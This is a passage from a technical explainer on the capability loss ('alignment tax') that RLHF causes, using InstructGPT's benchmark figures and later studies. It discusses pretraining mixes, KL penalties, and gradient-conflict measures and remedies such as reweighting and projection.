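The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. All of them are *few-shot* scores, meaning that the prompt included worked examples of the task.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
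| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or comparing numbers. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and BLEU compares a translation with a human one. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text.

PPO without the pretraining mix lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2, 7.5 on DROP and 13.4 on translation. The mix restored SQuADv2 to GPT-3's level and recovered about three quarters of the other two losses. On HellaSwag, PPO with the mix (PPO-ptx) outperformed GPT-3. The model's answer on this test is the continuation with the highest average log probability per token, which is very close to what pretraining optimises, and the mix gave the model about two million more pretraining examples.

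Sentiment classification stayed at 0.944 after PPO, and accuracy at judging whether one statement follows from another rose from 0.614 to 0.711. The large losses were on tasks where the model had to write a short, exact answer or a translation. Summarisation scores rose, but the published table has identical figures for two summarisation tests, so one row is probably a copying error.

Ouyang and colleagues write that PPO-ptx still lags behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2. This is true zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt, where PPO-ptx scores 59.85 and GPT-3 scores 64.30, but their few-shot scores are level.

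Comparing zero-shot and few-shot scores also helps distinguish a lost ability from a changed answer style. On DROP, the SFT model scored 15.79 without examples, far below GPT-3's 27.53. With examples it scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3's few-shot score. It could evidently still do the task, but without examples it probably answered in a form that scores poorly. If the correct answer is "25 to 44", the reply "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" gets only about half the available score for word overlap. The PPO model also improved with examples, from 13.08 to 27.78, but remained well below GPT-3, so format alone does not explain its loss.

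Some of the losses came before PPO. The SFT model was already 3.9 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 4.9 on translation and 0.05 on HellaSwag. However, the SFT column describes the model trained for 16 passes over the example answers, and PPO started from a different model, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining data. At 1.3 billion parameters, starting models of that kind scored above GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2 before PPO. Subtracting the SFT column from the PPO column can therefore understate PPO's damage.

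### How the mix enters an update

For each minibatch of 64 episodes, the program computes the PPO gradient, then computes the likelihood gradient on pretraining text and multiplies it by γ = 27.8. It adds the two gradients before the optimiser takes a step. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples per episode, or 512 per minibatch, drawn at random from GPT-3's training data.

The added likelihood gradient is small at first because the model already predicts pretraining text well. It grows as reward training moves the weights away from their starting point, and it pulls them back. If the reward gradient stays roughly constant and the likelihood is close to its maximum, the weights settle at a distance proportional to 1/γ, and the lost likelihood is proportional to 1/γ². Doubling γ then halves the drift and cuts the lost likelihood to a quarter. The likelihood gradient doesn't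 oppose weight changes that leave predictions on pretraining text unaffected, so the policy can still learn to earn reward.

InstructGPT's coefficient of 27.8 is not comparable with the γ of 0.25 in the three-response example, which summed log probabilities over a full answer and measured reward in nats. If the 27.8 applied to a sum over a 2,000-token document, an improvement of 0.001 nats per token would count as much as 56 points of reward, and the preference score would hardly matter. The code probably averaged over tokens, in which case the same improvement would count as much as about 0.03 points. Anyone copying the coefficient has to check how their program averages both losses.

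Ouyang and colleagues varied several settings around this design, mostly with the 1.3-billion-parameter model:

| Setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| γ | A range of values | 20 or more repaired DROP and SQuADv2; reward fell as γ rose |
| Pretraining examples per episode | 4, 8 and 32 | With 4, pretraining loss often rose during training; 32 gave better human ratings in early tests but took several times as long |
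| Pretraining share of the starting model's data | 0%, 10% and 50% | 10% gave the best human ratings, but the choice had little effect |
| Episodes | 256,000 and 512,000 | In the longer runs, DROP and SQuADv2 scores drifted from above GPT-3's to slightly below |

Human ratings barely changed with γ, and a value of 27.8 worked at all three model sizes. The number of pretraining examples matters even at a fixed γ because the likelihood gradient is estimated from a sample. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using 32 examples per episode instead of 4 cuts the error to about a third. A large γ multiplies this error along with the useful part of the gradient, so raising γ without adding pretraining text may help less than expected.

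The mix also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

### Why a larger KL penalty did not repair the losses

A stronger KL penalty would be a simpler remedy, since it needs no extra data. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by setting γ to zero and raising β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. They used GPT-3 as the reference model in these runs, so the penalty pulled the policy towards the model whose scores they wanted to recover. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

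The KL penalty acts only on the training prompts, and few of them involved the abilities the model lost. About 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and only 2.6% of the prompts were questions about a supplied text.

The one-layer example of interference, in which the feature vectors of the chat prompt and the web page had a cosine of 0.5, shows why a larger β is an inefficient remedy. The penalty can change the weights only along the chat prompt's feature vector, so it can return the web page's logits to their original values only by undoing the whole change on the chat prompt and giving up all the reward. A likelihood term on the web page can change the weights along the web page's feature vector. It can restore the web page's logits completely while leaving three quarters of the change on the chat prompt, and further reward steps can recover the rest.

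Sampling error in the gradient estimates may also contribute. At β = 2 the policy can gain very little reward, but this error remains. Ouyang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates so that even small gradients produce steps of roughly normal size. Some of those steps could worsen predictions on other text without any benefit on the training prompts. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why scores stayed low even in runs where the policy could gain little reward.

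### What the mix costs

Mixing in eight pretraining examples per episode doubled the training time. Even so, the full PPO-ptx run at 175 billion parameters used only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The mix also lowered the scores the reward model gave to responses on held-out prompts. Labellers' preferences changed little, although on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than those trained with PPO alone.

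A more troubling decline appeared on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The table shows the share of answers that were both true and informative when the prompt included a few example questions and answers.

| Model | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.193 | 0.186 | 0.251 |
| PPO | 0.524 | 0.574 | 0.752 |
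| PPO-ptx | 0.285 | 0.464 | 0.689 |

The pretraining mix removed almost three quarters of PPO's improvement at 1.3 billion parameters and about an eighth at 175 billion. This is probably because web text often repeats these misconceptions, so more training on it makes the false answers more probable again. Questions and answers in this format also appear on web pages, so the two objectives sometimes raise the probability of different continuations of nearly the same text. In those cases, the mix shifts probability toward the continuations found on the web.

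The result also depends on the prompt. When the instructions told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the largest PPO-ptx model scored 0.494 and the largest PPO model 0.382. The PPO model gave true answers more often, but more of them were uninformative.

A pretraining mix therefore preserves bad habits as well as useful abilities. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering the pretraining data in the mix to reduce toxic output, and filtering could also remove pages that repeat known falsehoods. But if the filter removes too much, the model could lose abilities that the discarded text would have helped preserve.

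### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters without a pretraining mix or a separate stage of training on written answers. They started from a model trained to imitate its own behaviour under a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. On average across seven benchmarks, small models lost ability, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on zero-shot tests and kept their few-shot scores. Bai and colleagues call this an "alignment bonus".

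InstructGPT's results do not show the same trend. Without the mix, PPO lowered few-shot scores relative to GPT-3 by these amounts:

| Test | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| French to English | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |

The largest model lost the most on every test. On translation it even ended below the 6-billion-parameter PPO model, at 26.58 against 29.96.

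The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. On most of Bai and colleagues' benchmarks, the model chooses an answer or completes a sentence, while InstructGPT's large losses were on tasks that require longer or more exact writing. Bai and colleagues' large models improved on all seven benchmarks except TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. However, the results do conflict on HellaSwag, which is in both sets. Bai and colleagues' large models improved on it, while the score of InstructGPT's largest PPO model fell from 0.791 to 0.759.

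Tuning may also have mattered. Ouyang and colleagues were able to try only two learning rates at 175 billion parameters, and they used a 6-billion-parameter critic for every policy. A small critic may estimate advantages poorly for a much larger policy, which would make the policy's updates noisier. Bai and colleagues point out a confounder in their own work. They collected the human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, so the comparisons suited large policies better than small ones.

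Some of the alignment bonus may come from better instruction following rather than new ability. The gains appeared in zero-shot tests, where the model has to work out what is being asked, and disappeared when examples made this clear. Programming shows a similar pattern. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF on ordinary conversation, with almost no code in the training prompts, to models already fine-tuned on Python. On HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short functions, small models got worse and large ones improved. But a suitable prompt helped the original 52-billion-parameter code model slightly more than RLHF did.

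Their experiments also show that a model can lose likelihood without losing ability. After RLHF, the models kept or raised their benchmark scores, but they were more than ten times less likely to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. This is a large error on ordinary text under the likelihood objective, though it may be an improvement for an assistant.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less than SFT?

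Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that training on good answers with SFT alone, a natural alternative if PPO damages other abilities, can make forgetting worse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and HumanEval, and trained dozens of models to compare each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. GRPO improved the new skill while the old scores stayed nearly constant. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial losses elsewhere, especially in mathematics.

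Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far each method moves the policy. Many different policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to where it started because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model has two correct answers, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one with 0.6. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling the others to 0.75 and 0.25 gives the closest fully correct policy, which is 0.92 nats of reverse KL from the original model. SFT on demonstrations that always use the second answer leads to a policy that is also always right but is 2.30 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, policy gradient training on a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest fully correct policy.

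To look for the cause of forgetting, they also trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how well it could still classify clothing. The forward KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.96). Reverse KL explained 93%, and the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

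Two further tests suggest that the choice of algorithm matters less for forgetting than the distribution it reaches. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a network on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original network's outputs, it forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, training on the model's own samples reduced forgetting. A simplified method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT.

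This protection should be weaker with a preference reward. Such a reward usually favours a single best answer, so training has no set of equally good policies from which to choose the one nearest the starting policy. Huang and colleagues' runs showed that a learned reward can move a policy far from where it started.

InstructGPT's scores also show the opposite pattern. The largest SFT model kept more of its ability than the PPO model on SQuADv2, DROP and translation, and less only on HellaSwag. It is harder to explain why the larger KL penalty failed if forgetting depends mainly on KL divergence from the original model. One possible explanation is that the penalty limits reverse KL, whereas forward KL was the better predictor of forgetting. Another is that forward KL accounted for only 71% of the variation in forgetting, so there may be other causes. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not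 know why a large shift on the new task damages old abilities, or whether the relation between KL and forgetting holds for the largest models.

### Measurements from 2026

More recent work finds anything from a clear tax to none at all. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained open models on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or PPO. General ability is the average of five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the harmlessness data, the results were:

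| Comparisons used | General ability | Held-out comparisons ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.86 | 45.25% |
| All | 71.44 | 53.92% |
| Random 5% | 75.78 | 52.25% |
| Selected 5% | 75.93 | 56.07% |

Training on a random 5% of the data gave about 80% of the improvement in ranking and 20% of the loss in general ability, so most of the loss came from training that added little. Selecting the data carefully improved the ranking further but preserved only another 0.15 points of general ability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost less, falling from 81.52 to 80.03 when trained on all the data. The ranking test measures only whether the model gives the preferred answer a higher log probability, not whether people would like the answers it writes.

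Kim and colleagues also split the data into fifths to see which comparisons did the most damage. The worst fifth contained pairs where the original model gave one answer a much higher average log probability per token than the other. Training on it lowered the score by 3.48 points, compared with 0.08 for the fifth with the smallest differences. Further training brings little benefit if the model already gives the right answer a higher probability, and it has to change the weights a lot if the wrong answer starts with a much higher one.

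Comparisons that share more vocabulary with the general tests did not appear to interfere more, contrary to expectations. Forgetting was 0.95 points for the fifth of comparisons with the least shared vocabulary and 0.85 points for the fifth with the most. Interference depends on the network's internal features, which word overlap seems to predict poorly.

Other studies add alignment data at different stages of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added it during pretraining and found a loss of 2 to 4 percentage points in average benchmark performance, with little change in factual knowledge or instruction following. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with alignment-focused data and found no loss. Accuracy was higher than in a run that used the same amount of computation without that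 data, rising from 0.715 to 0.762 on GPQA (difficult science questions) and from 0.234 to 0.305 on SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering). Both runs used reinforcement learning, so the comparison measures the effect of the alignment data, not of reinforcement learning itself. The other 95% of the data may also have helped maintain those skills.

By contrast, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites work by Munjal and colleagues in which pretrained models did better on reasoning benchmarks than their aligned versions. The tax depends on the data, the amount of training and the tests. None of these experiments repeats the comparison of PPO with and without a pretraining mix, so InstructGPT's figures remain the most direct evidence for the method, even though the models are old.

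### When the pretraining data is unavailable

Developers who start from an open-weight model usually can't obtain its pretraining corpus. Kim and colleagues list several existing remedies for forgetting, including replaying old data, generating text with the model itself, distillation and merging models, but note that researchers have mainly studied them for supervised fine-tuning. For a likelihood term in PPO, there are four plausible sources of text:

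| Source | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text, books and code | Abilities found in the chosen text | May differ from the original corpus |
| Text sampled from the pretrained model | The model's most common predictions | Rarely covers unusual subjects and repeats the model's errors |
| Public text, with the pretrained model's probabilities as targets | The model's predictions on the chosen text | Needs the pretrained model in memory |
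| SFT data | Behaviour on the SFT prompts | Usually small and narrow, and competes with the reward |

Public text is the closest substitute for the original pretraining data, and it lets a developer choose which abilities to protect, for example by including French text to preserve the model's French. If the model initially fits some of this text poorly, the likelihood term will also teach it something new, which uses up part of each update.

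The third option, a form of distillation, avoids that problem. Its target is the pretrained model's full probability distribution rather than the single token that comes next, so the added term is the forward KL divergence from the pretrained model to the policy. Suppose both models give three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the document continues with the second. The ordinary likelihood gradient on the logits is −0.6, 0.7 and −0.1, even though the policy has not changed. These errors cancel only on average over many documents. With the pretrained model's probabilities as the target, the gradient is zero until the policy drifts. Distillation may therefore need less text than the eight examples per episode used in InstructGPT.

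The distillation target should come from the pretrained model rather than the SFT model that PPO already keeps in memory. InstructGPT's largest SFT model had lost almost 5 points on translation, and a policy trained to match such a model would learn the same weakness. Distillation should also use ordinary documents rather than chat prompts, because on chat prompts it would pull the policy back towards the behaviour that RLHF is meant to change.

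SFT data is the most convenient substitute for pretraining data because the developer already has it, but it is poorly suited to the purpose. InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 example answers averaged about 40 tokens, for a total of around half a million. To supply as many examples as the pretraining mix, a run would have to repeat each answer about 160 times, and the SFT models began to overfit after a single pass. The data was also almost entirely in English. Its prompts resemble those used for PPO, so a likelihood term on it would compete directly with the reward.

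A broad collection of instruction data would be less repetitive. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks with instructions, but only to create baselines for InstructGPT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. Such data therefore cannot replace preference training, though Ouyang and colleagues expect the most broadly capable model to combine both kinds. If mixed into PPO training, instruction data would probably protect reading comprehension and classification better than open-ended prediction of web text, because those are the tasks it contains.

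## Measuring and reducing gradient conflict

Ouyang and colleagues chose γ by training models with different values and testing the finished models. A check that uses only the gradients of the two objectives takes less compute. It can be run at any checkpoint and shows whether the next step towards a higher reward will also lower the likelihood of a given text.

### Taking the measurement

The measurement needs two backward passes with the weights held fixed. The first computes $g_r$, the gradient of the PPO policy objective, on a batch of prompts with freshly sampled responses. It leaves out the critic's loss, which belongs to neither objective. Clipping has no effect because every probability ratio is 1 on fresh samples. The second pass clears the gradients and computes $g_\ell$, the gradient of the average log-likelihood of a batch of text. Training code usually minimises losses, and computing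 one gradient from a loss and the other from an objective would reverse the sign of the result.

The two summary numbers are

$$g_r \cdot g_\ell \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos(g_r, g_\ell) = \frac{g_r \cdot g_\ell}{\|g_r\|\,\|g_\ell\|}$$

The inner product predicts the effect of a small step. In the three-response example after one reward step, $g_r$ is (−0.312, 0.138, 0.174), $g_\ell$ is (0.111, −0.083, −0.028), and their inner product is −0.051. A further reward step of size 0.1 should therefore lower the log-likelihood by about 0.0051 nats, and the exact decrease is 0.0054. The cosine, −0.94, doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, so it is easier to compare between checkpoints but doesn't predict how much a step will lower the likelihood.

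The kind of conflict measured depends on the text used. SFT answers to the training prompts show competition for probability, and unrelated pretraining text shows interference, so it is best to measure them separately. If the reward includes the KL penalty, $g_r$ also includes the penalty's pull towards the reference model, so the result is the conflict that remains after the penalty.

It also helps to measure the cosine in each layer separately. The inner product for the whole model is the sum of the layers' inner products, so layers with long gradients dominate it. Suppose both gradients have length 10 in one layer, with a cosine of 0.05, and length 1 in another, with a cosine of −0.9. The cosine for the two layers together is 0.04, even though the gradients conflict severely in the second layer.

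A gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB in 16-bit precision. The program can store $g_r$, multiply it by each layer's part of $g_\ell$ as the second pass produces it, and then discard that part. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) saves more memory by using only the last layer's gradients, but this can miss conflict in earlier layers.

### Noise, gradient length and Adam

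Sampling noise makes the gradients measured from a batch longer. If the noise in the reward and likelihood batches is independent, it doesn't change the inner product on average, so the measured cosine moves towards zero. For example, suppose the true cosine is −0.5, and signal makes up 10% of the squared length of the measured reward gradient and 50% of the squared length of the measured likelihood gradient. The measured cosine will then be about −0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.5), or −0.11.

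A second batch for each objective allows a correction for sampling noise in the measured cosine between the reward and likelihood gradients. The cosine between the gradients of two independent reward batches estimates the share of signal in the reward gradient, and two independent text batches provide the same estimate for the likelihood gradient. Dividing the measured cosine by the square root of the product of these two shares estimates the true cosine.

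Noise and differences between prompts can also produce negative cosines between gradients of a single objective. *GUPO* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of different questions in the same GRPO minibatch. Of 563 pairs, 262 (46.5%) had a negative cosine. Minibatches with many such pairs tended to produce smaller improvements on validation data, and some made the model worse. A negative cosine between one small reward batch and one small text batch is therefore weak evidence that the objectives themselves conflict.

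After a well-fitted SFT stage, the likelihood gradient on the SFT answers is close to zero, so the measured gradient is mostly noise and its cosine means little. Late in a run with a pretraining mix, the cosine may approach −1, its value at the optimum of the weighted sum, so a strongly negative cosine at that stage doesn't mean that training has gone wrong.

Finally, the optimiser moves the weights in a different direction from $g_r$. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient, which includes gradients from earlier batches, by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. To measure the step's real effect, the program can save the weights, take a training step and compute the inner product of the weight change with $g_\ell$. If the training step includes a pretraining mix, the result is the combined effect of both terms.

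### A conflict ratio near one half

The most direct published figures on gradient conflict between SFT and reinforcement learning come from Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an SFT loss and a GRPO loss together, using mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Their "gradient conflict ratio" averaged 0.505 over 100 steps, and its ten-step averages stayed between 0.499 and 0.513. They interpret this as a lasting conflict between the objectives.

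That interpretation depends on how the ratio is defined, and they give no formula. The ratio can't be the share of steps with a negative cosine, because an average over ten steps would then be a multiple of 0.1. Their related measure, *sign interference*, is the share of parameters that SFT and reinforcement learning changed in opposite directions. If the conflict ratio similarly counts opposite signs, two unrelated gradients would also score about 0.5, since each parameter has an even chance of a mismatch.

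If the entries of two gradients follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, the share of opposite signs is $\arccos(c)/\pi$, where $c$ is the cosine between the gradients. A ratio of 0.505 corresponds to a cosine of only −0.016. In the three-response example, where the conflict is severe, all three signs are opposite, so the ratio is 1. But counting signs gives every parameter the same weight, so it could miss a strong conflict in a few parameters with large gradients.

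Sign interference between the finished models was 44.91%. By the same formula, this corresponds to a cosine of about +0.16, or slight agreement. Yuan and colleagues report that interference fell to 7.1% when they kept only the largest tenth of the changes from each kind of training. Most of this fall results from how they count, because once 90% of SFT's changes are zero, most parameters can't have opposite signs, whether or not the remaining changes agree.

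They also found that the total weight change from SFT was about 30 times as large as that from reinforcement learning. This difference may reflect the training settings more than the objectives. In the runs they trained themselves, the learning rate was 50 times as high for SFT as for GRPO, and with an optimiser such as Adam, step size depends mainly on the learning rate. The 30-fold figure came from public checkpoints rather than these runs, so this explanation is only a possibility.

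The benchmark scores are stronger evidence that joint training can fail. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the model trained with GRPO plus an SFT loss scored 40.1, compared with 44.1 for SFT alone and 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone. SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 48.2, so both signals were useful, but adding them with the chosen weights was worse than using either one.

### Conflict between tasks

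Some work uses similar terminology for a different conflict, between training tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and code. When they trained on one task after another, SFT reduced the model's original performance by 23.1% on average, while GRPO improved it by 24.9%. The weight changes from GRPO on different tasks were almost orthogonal, with cosines of around 0.00001. Those from SFT had cosines with absolute values of 0.1 to 1, and some were negative.

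Their theory attributes the difference to GRPO's advantages, which add up to zero for each question, so any gradient direction that all the sampled answers share cancels out. What remains depends on differences between the answers, which vary from task to task. SFT has no such cancellation. But a large positive cosine between two tasks' gradients means that, to first order, training on one should help the other, so the size of the cosine alone doesn't explain why SFT forgets.

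The theory compares SFT across tasks and reinforcement learning across tasks, but it doesn't cover conflict between a likelihood gradient and a reward gradient. In the three-response example, the advantages also average to zero, yet the cosine between the reward and likelihood gradients is −0.94.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, tested conflict between tasks by merging pairs of models trained on different tasks. After merging with TIES, which drops small weight changes and settles sign conflicts by vote, SFT models lost 28.7% of their instruction-following performance, PPO models lost 2.5%, and GRPO models lost 0.3%. The result therefore extends to PPO, but the experiments used only rewards that a program can check.

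Li, Zhang and colleagues used PPO with learned preference rewards. In their experiments with Mistral-7B, the conflict was between helpfulness and harmlessness. PPO on the helpfulness reward alone raised the helpfulness score from 2.33 to 9.52 but lowered the harmlessness score from 1.78 to −11.77. Both objectives were rewards, so these figures don't measure a conflict between reward and likelihood.

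| Work | Training | Conflict studied | Learned preference reward with PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | SFT and GRPO | Likelihood and reward | No |
| Guo and colleagues | GRPO | Questions in one minibatch | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | SFT or GRPO | Different tasks | No |
| Ren and colleagues | SFT, PPO, GRPO and others | Different tasks | PPO, but with checkable rewards |
| Li and colleagues | PPO | Two preference rewards | Yes |

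None of these five works measures the angle between a preference-reward gradient from PPO and a likelihood gradient, so a developer who needs it for a particular run has to measure it.

### Reweighting the two losses

The simplest remedy is to change γ, the weight of the likelihood term. In the three-response example, a small step along $g_r + \gamma g_\ell$ raises both reward and likelihood to first order when γ is between 2.55 and 2.88. A smaller γ raises reward but lowers likelihood, and a larger γ does the opposite.

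The upper limit equals the lower limit divided by the square of the cosine. At a cosine of −0.47, the upper limit would be about 4.5 times the lower one, which would make γ much easier to choose. The limits also change during training as the gradients change length, but a fixed γ does not adjust.

*Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes this trade-off in a PPO run with a learned reward and an added pretraining gradient. When the coefficient on that gradient was too large, it interfered with learning from the reward model, and when it was too small, it barely reduced the alignment tax. The method needed much more pretraining data than PPO data to work. With that reward model, the KL penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not code and mathematics. InstructGPT's results on reading comprehension were different, so whether PPO needs the pretraining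 gradient depends partly on the reward model and the training data.

An algorithm can also set the weights at every step. The Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) chooses positive weights that add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible. In the example, the weights are 0.26 for reward and 0.74 for likelihood, equivalent to γ = 2.8, so both objectives improve. But MGDA favours the objective with the shorter gradient. At a perfectly fitted SFT model, the likelihood gradient on the SFT answers is zero, so the shortest combination is also zero and training never starts.

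Li and colleagues reduce the imbalance between their two rewards by dividing each gradient by its length before combining them. Compared with plain MGDA, this raised the harmlessness score from 5.94 to 7.92 and the helpfulness score from 7.34 to 7.48 on one of their two datasets. Rescaling the likelihood gradient this way would be risky early in a run, when that gradient is short and mostly noise, because it would turn the noise into a full-sized update.

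### Dropping one loss when the gradients conflict

*GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. The model classifies a text by writing a guess, some reasoning and a final answer. An SFT loss trains the guess, and GRPO trains the rest with rewards for the right class and the right format. Each update uses both losses if the cosine between their gradients is positive, and only the GRPO loss otherwise.

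On four classification datasets, Qwen models of 3 and 4 billion parameters scored 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points higher with this method than with SFT alone. The advantage over GRPO was larger, at 9.95 points for the 3-billion-parameter model on a test of emotions in tweets. These comparisons change the output format, the separation of tokens and the conflict rule at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the conflict rule. The rule requires a separate gradient for each loss and enough memory to compare them.

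This rule drops the wrong loss if the goal is to protect old abilities. In the three-response example, the gradients conflict from the second step onwards, so the program would drop the likelihood term just when it was needed, and training would become ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to protect likelihood would have to drop the reward loss instead, which could stop learning altogether.

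If noise makes the cosine's sign close to random, the rule discards the likelihood loss on about half the steps. On average, this has much the same effect as halving γ, and changing γ directly takes less computation.

### Projecting one gradient away from the other

Projection removes only the part of a gradient that conflicts. The best-known version is PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training on several tasks at once. To protect likelihood, the program replaces the reward gradient with

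$$\tilde{g}_r = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_\ell}{\|g_\ell\|^2}\, g_\ell$$

whenever the inner product is negative. In the three-response example, the inner product is −0.0511 and the squared length of $g_\ell$ is 0.0201, so the program adds 2.55 times $g_\ell$ to the reward gradient:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient | −0.312 | 0.138 | 0.174 |
| Likelihood gradient × 2.55 | 0.283 | −0.212 | −0.071 |
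| Projected reward gradient | −0.029 | −0.074 | 0.103 |

The projected gradient is at right angles to $g_\ell$, so a small step along it leaves likelihood unchanged to first order. It moves probability mainly from B to C and leaves A, the most common answer, almost as it was. Larger steps still have some cost:

| Step of size 1 along | Change in mean reward | Change in log-likelihood, nats |
|---|---|---|
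| The reward gradient | +0.145 | −0.077 |
| The projected gradient | +0.019 | −0.0015 |

The two gradients are almost opposite here, so with projection the reward rises at only 12% of its former rate. With very small steps, the mean reward can increase only from 0.64 to about 0.66, out of a possible 2, before the gradients are exactly opposite and the projected gradient becomes zero.

Projection works much better against interference. Suppose $g_\ell$ comes instead from the web page in the earlier one-layer example, whose feature vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the chat prompt's. The weight gradients then have a cosine of −0.47, and projection keeps 78% of the rate at which reward rises. A projection meant to reduce the alignment tax should therefore compute $g_\ell$ on pretraining text or on tasks that use the abilities at risk, rather than on SFT answers to the training prompts.

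Adam can undo part of the protection. Its first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's components, so it would change the three logits by equal amounts, lowering A and B and raising C. That step has a cosine of −0.23 with $g_\ell$, even though the gradient given to Adam was orthogonal to $g_\ell$. Projecting the optimiser's finished step would restore the protection for likelihood but would no longer guarantee that the step raises the reward.

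Which gradient to project depends on which objective needs protection. In *CGL*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate one group of mobile apps after another. They found that agents trained with SFT learned new apps quickly but forgot old ones, while those trained with GRPO learned slowly and forgot less. Their method therefore keeps the GRPO gradient and removes the part of the SFT gradient that conflicts with it. In RLHF with a pretraining mix, the likelihood term protects the old abilities, so the same reasoning would favour removing the conflicting part of the reward gradient.

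### Projection in safety training

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests a form of projection that protects several abilities. The method computes a gradient on a small dataset for each ability, then removes the components along these directions from every safety gradient. Using separate directions for helpfulness and truthfulness worked better overall than using one direction from mixed data. About 100 to 200 examples per direction were enough.

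The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT and then DPO on safety data. WildChat and StrongReject test safety, SimpleQA tests answers to short factual questions, and IFEval tests instruction following. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Method | WildChat | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 16.00 | 44.83 | 3.33 | 64.33 |
| SFT, then DPO | 65.80 | 95.53 | 0.53 | 51.94 |
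| With weights averaged | 50.00 | 73.44 | 1.62 | 60.44 |
| With general data mixed in | 35.20 | 73.16 | 3.49 | 56.93 |
| With projection | 63.60 | 97.14 | 3.03 | 63.96 |

Projection recovered almost all the lost instruction following with little change in safety. The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less favourable. Its IFEval score rose from 43.25 to 57.67, still well below the original 67.28, while its WildChat score fell from 59.40 to 45.80.

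Qwen's average gain over ten tests, the main reported measure, rose from 33.98% to 42.74%. This measure averages percentage changes, so tests with very low initial scores count heavily. SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.8-point increase, although the model answers only about 3% of its questions correctly. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire improvement. The IFEval scores are better evidence that the method works.

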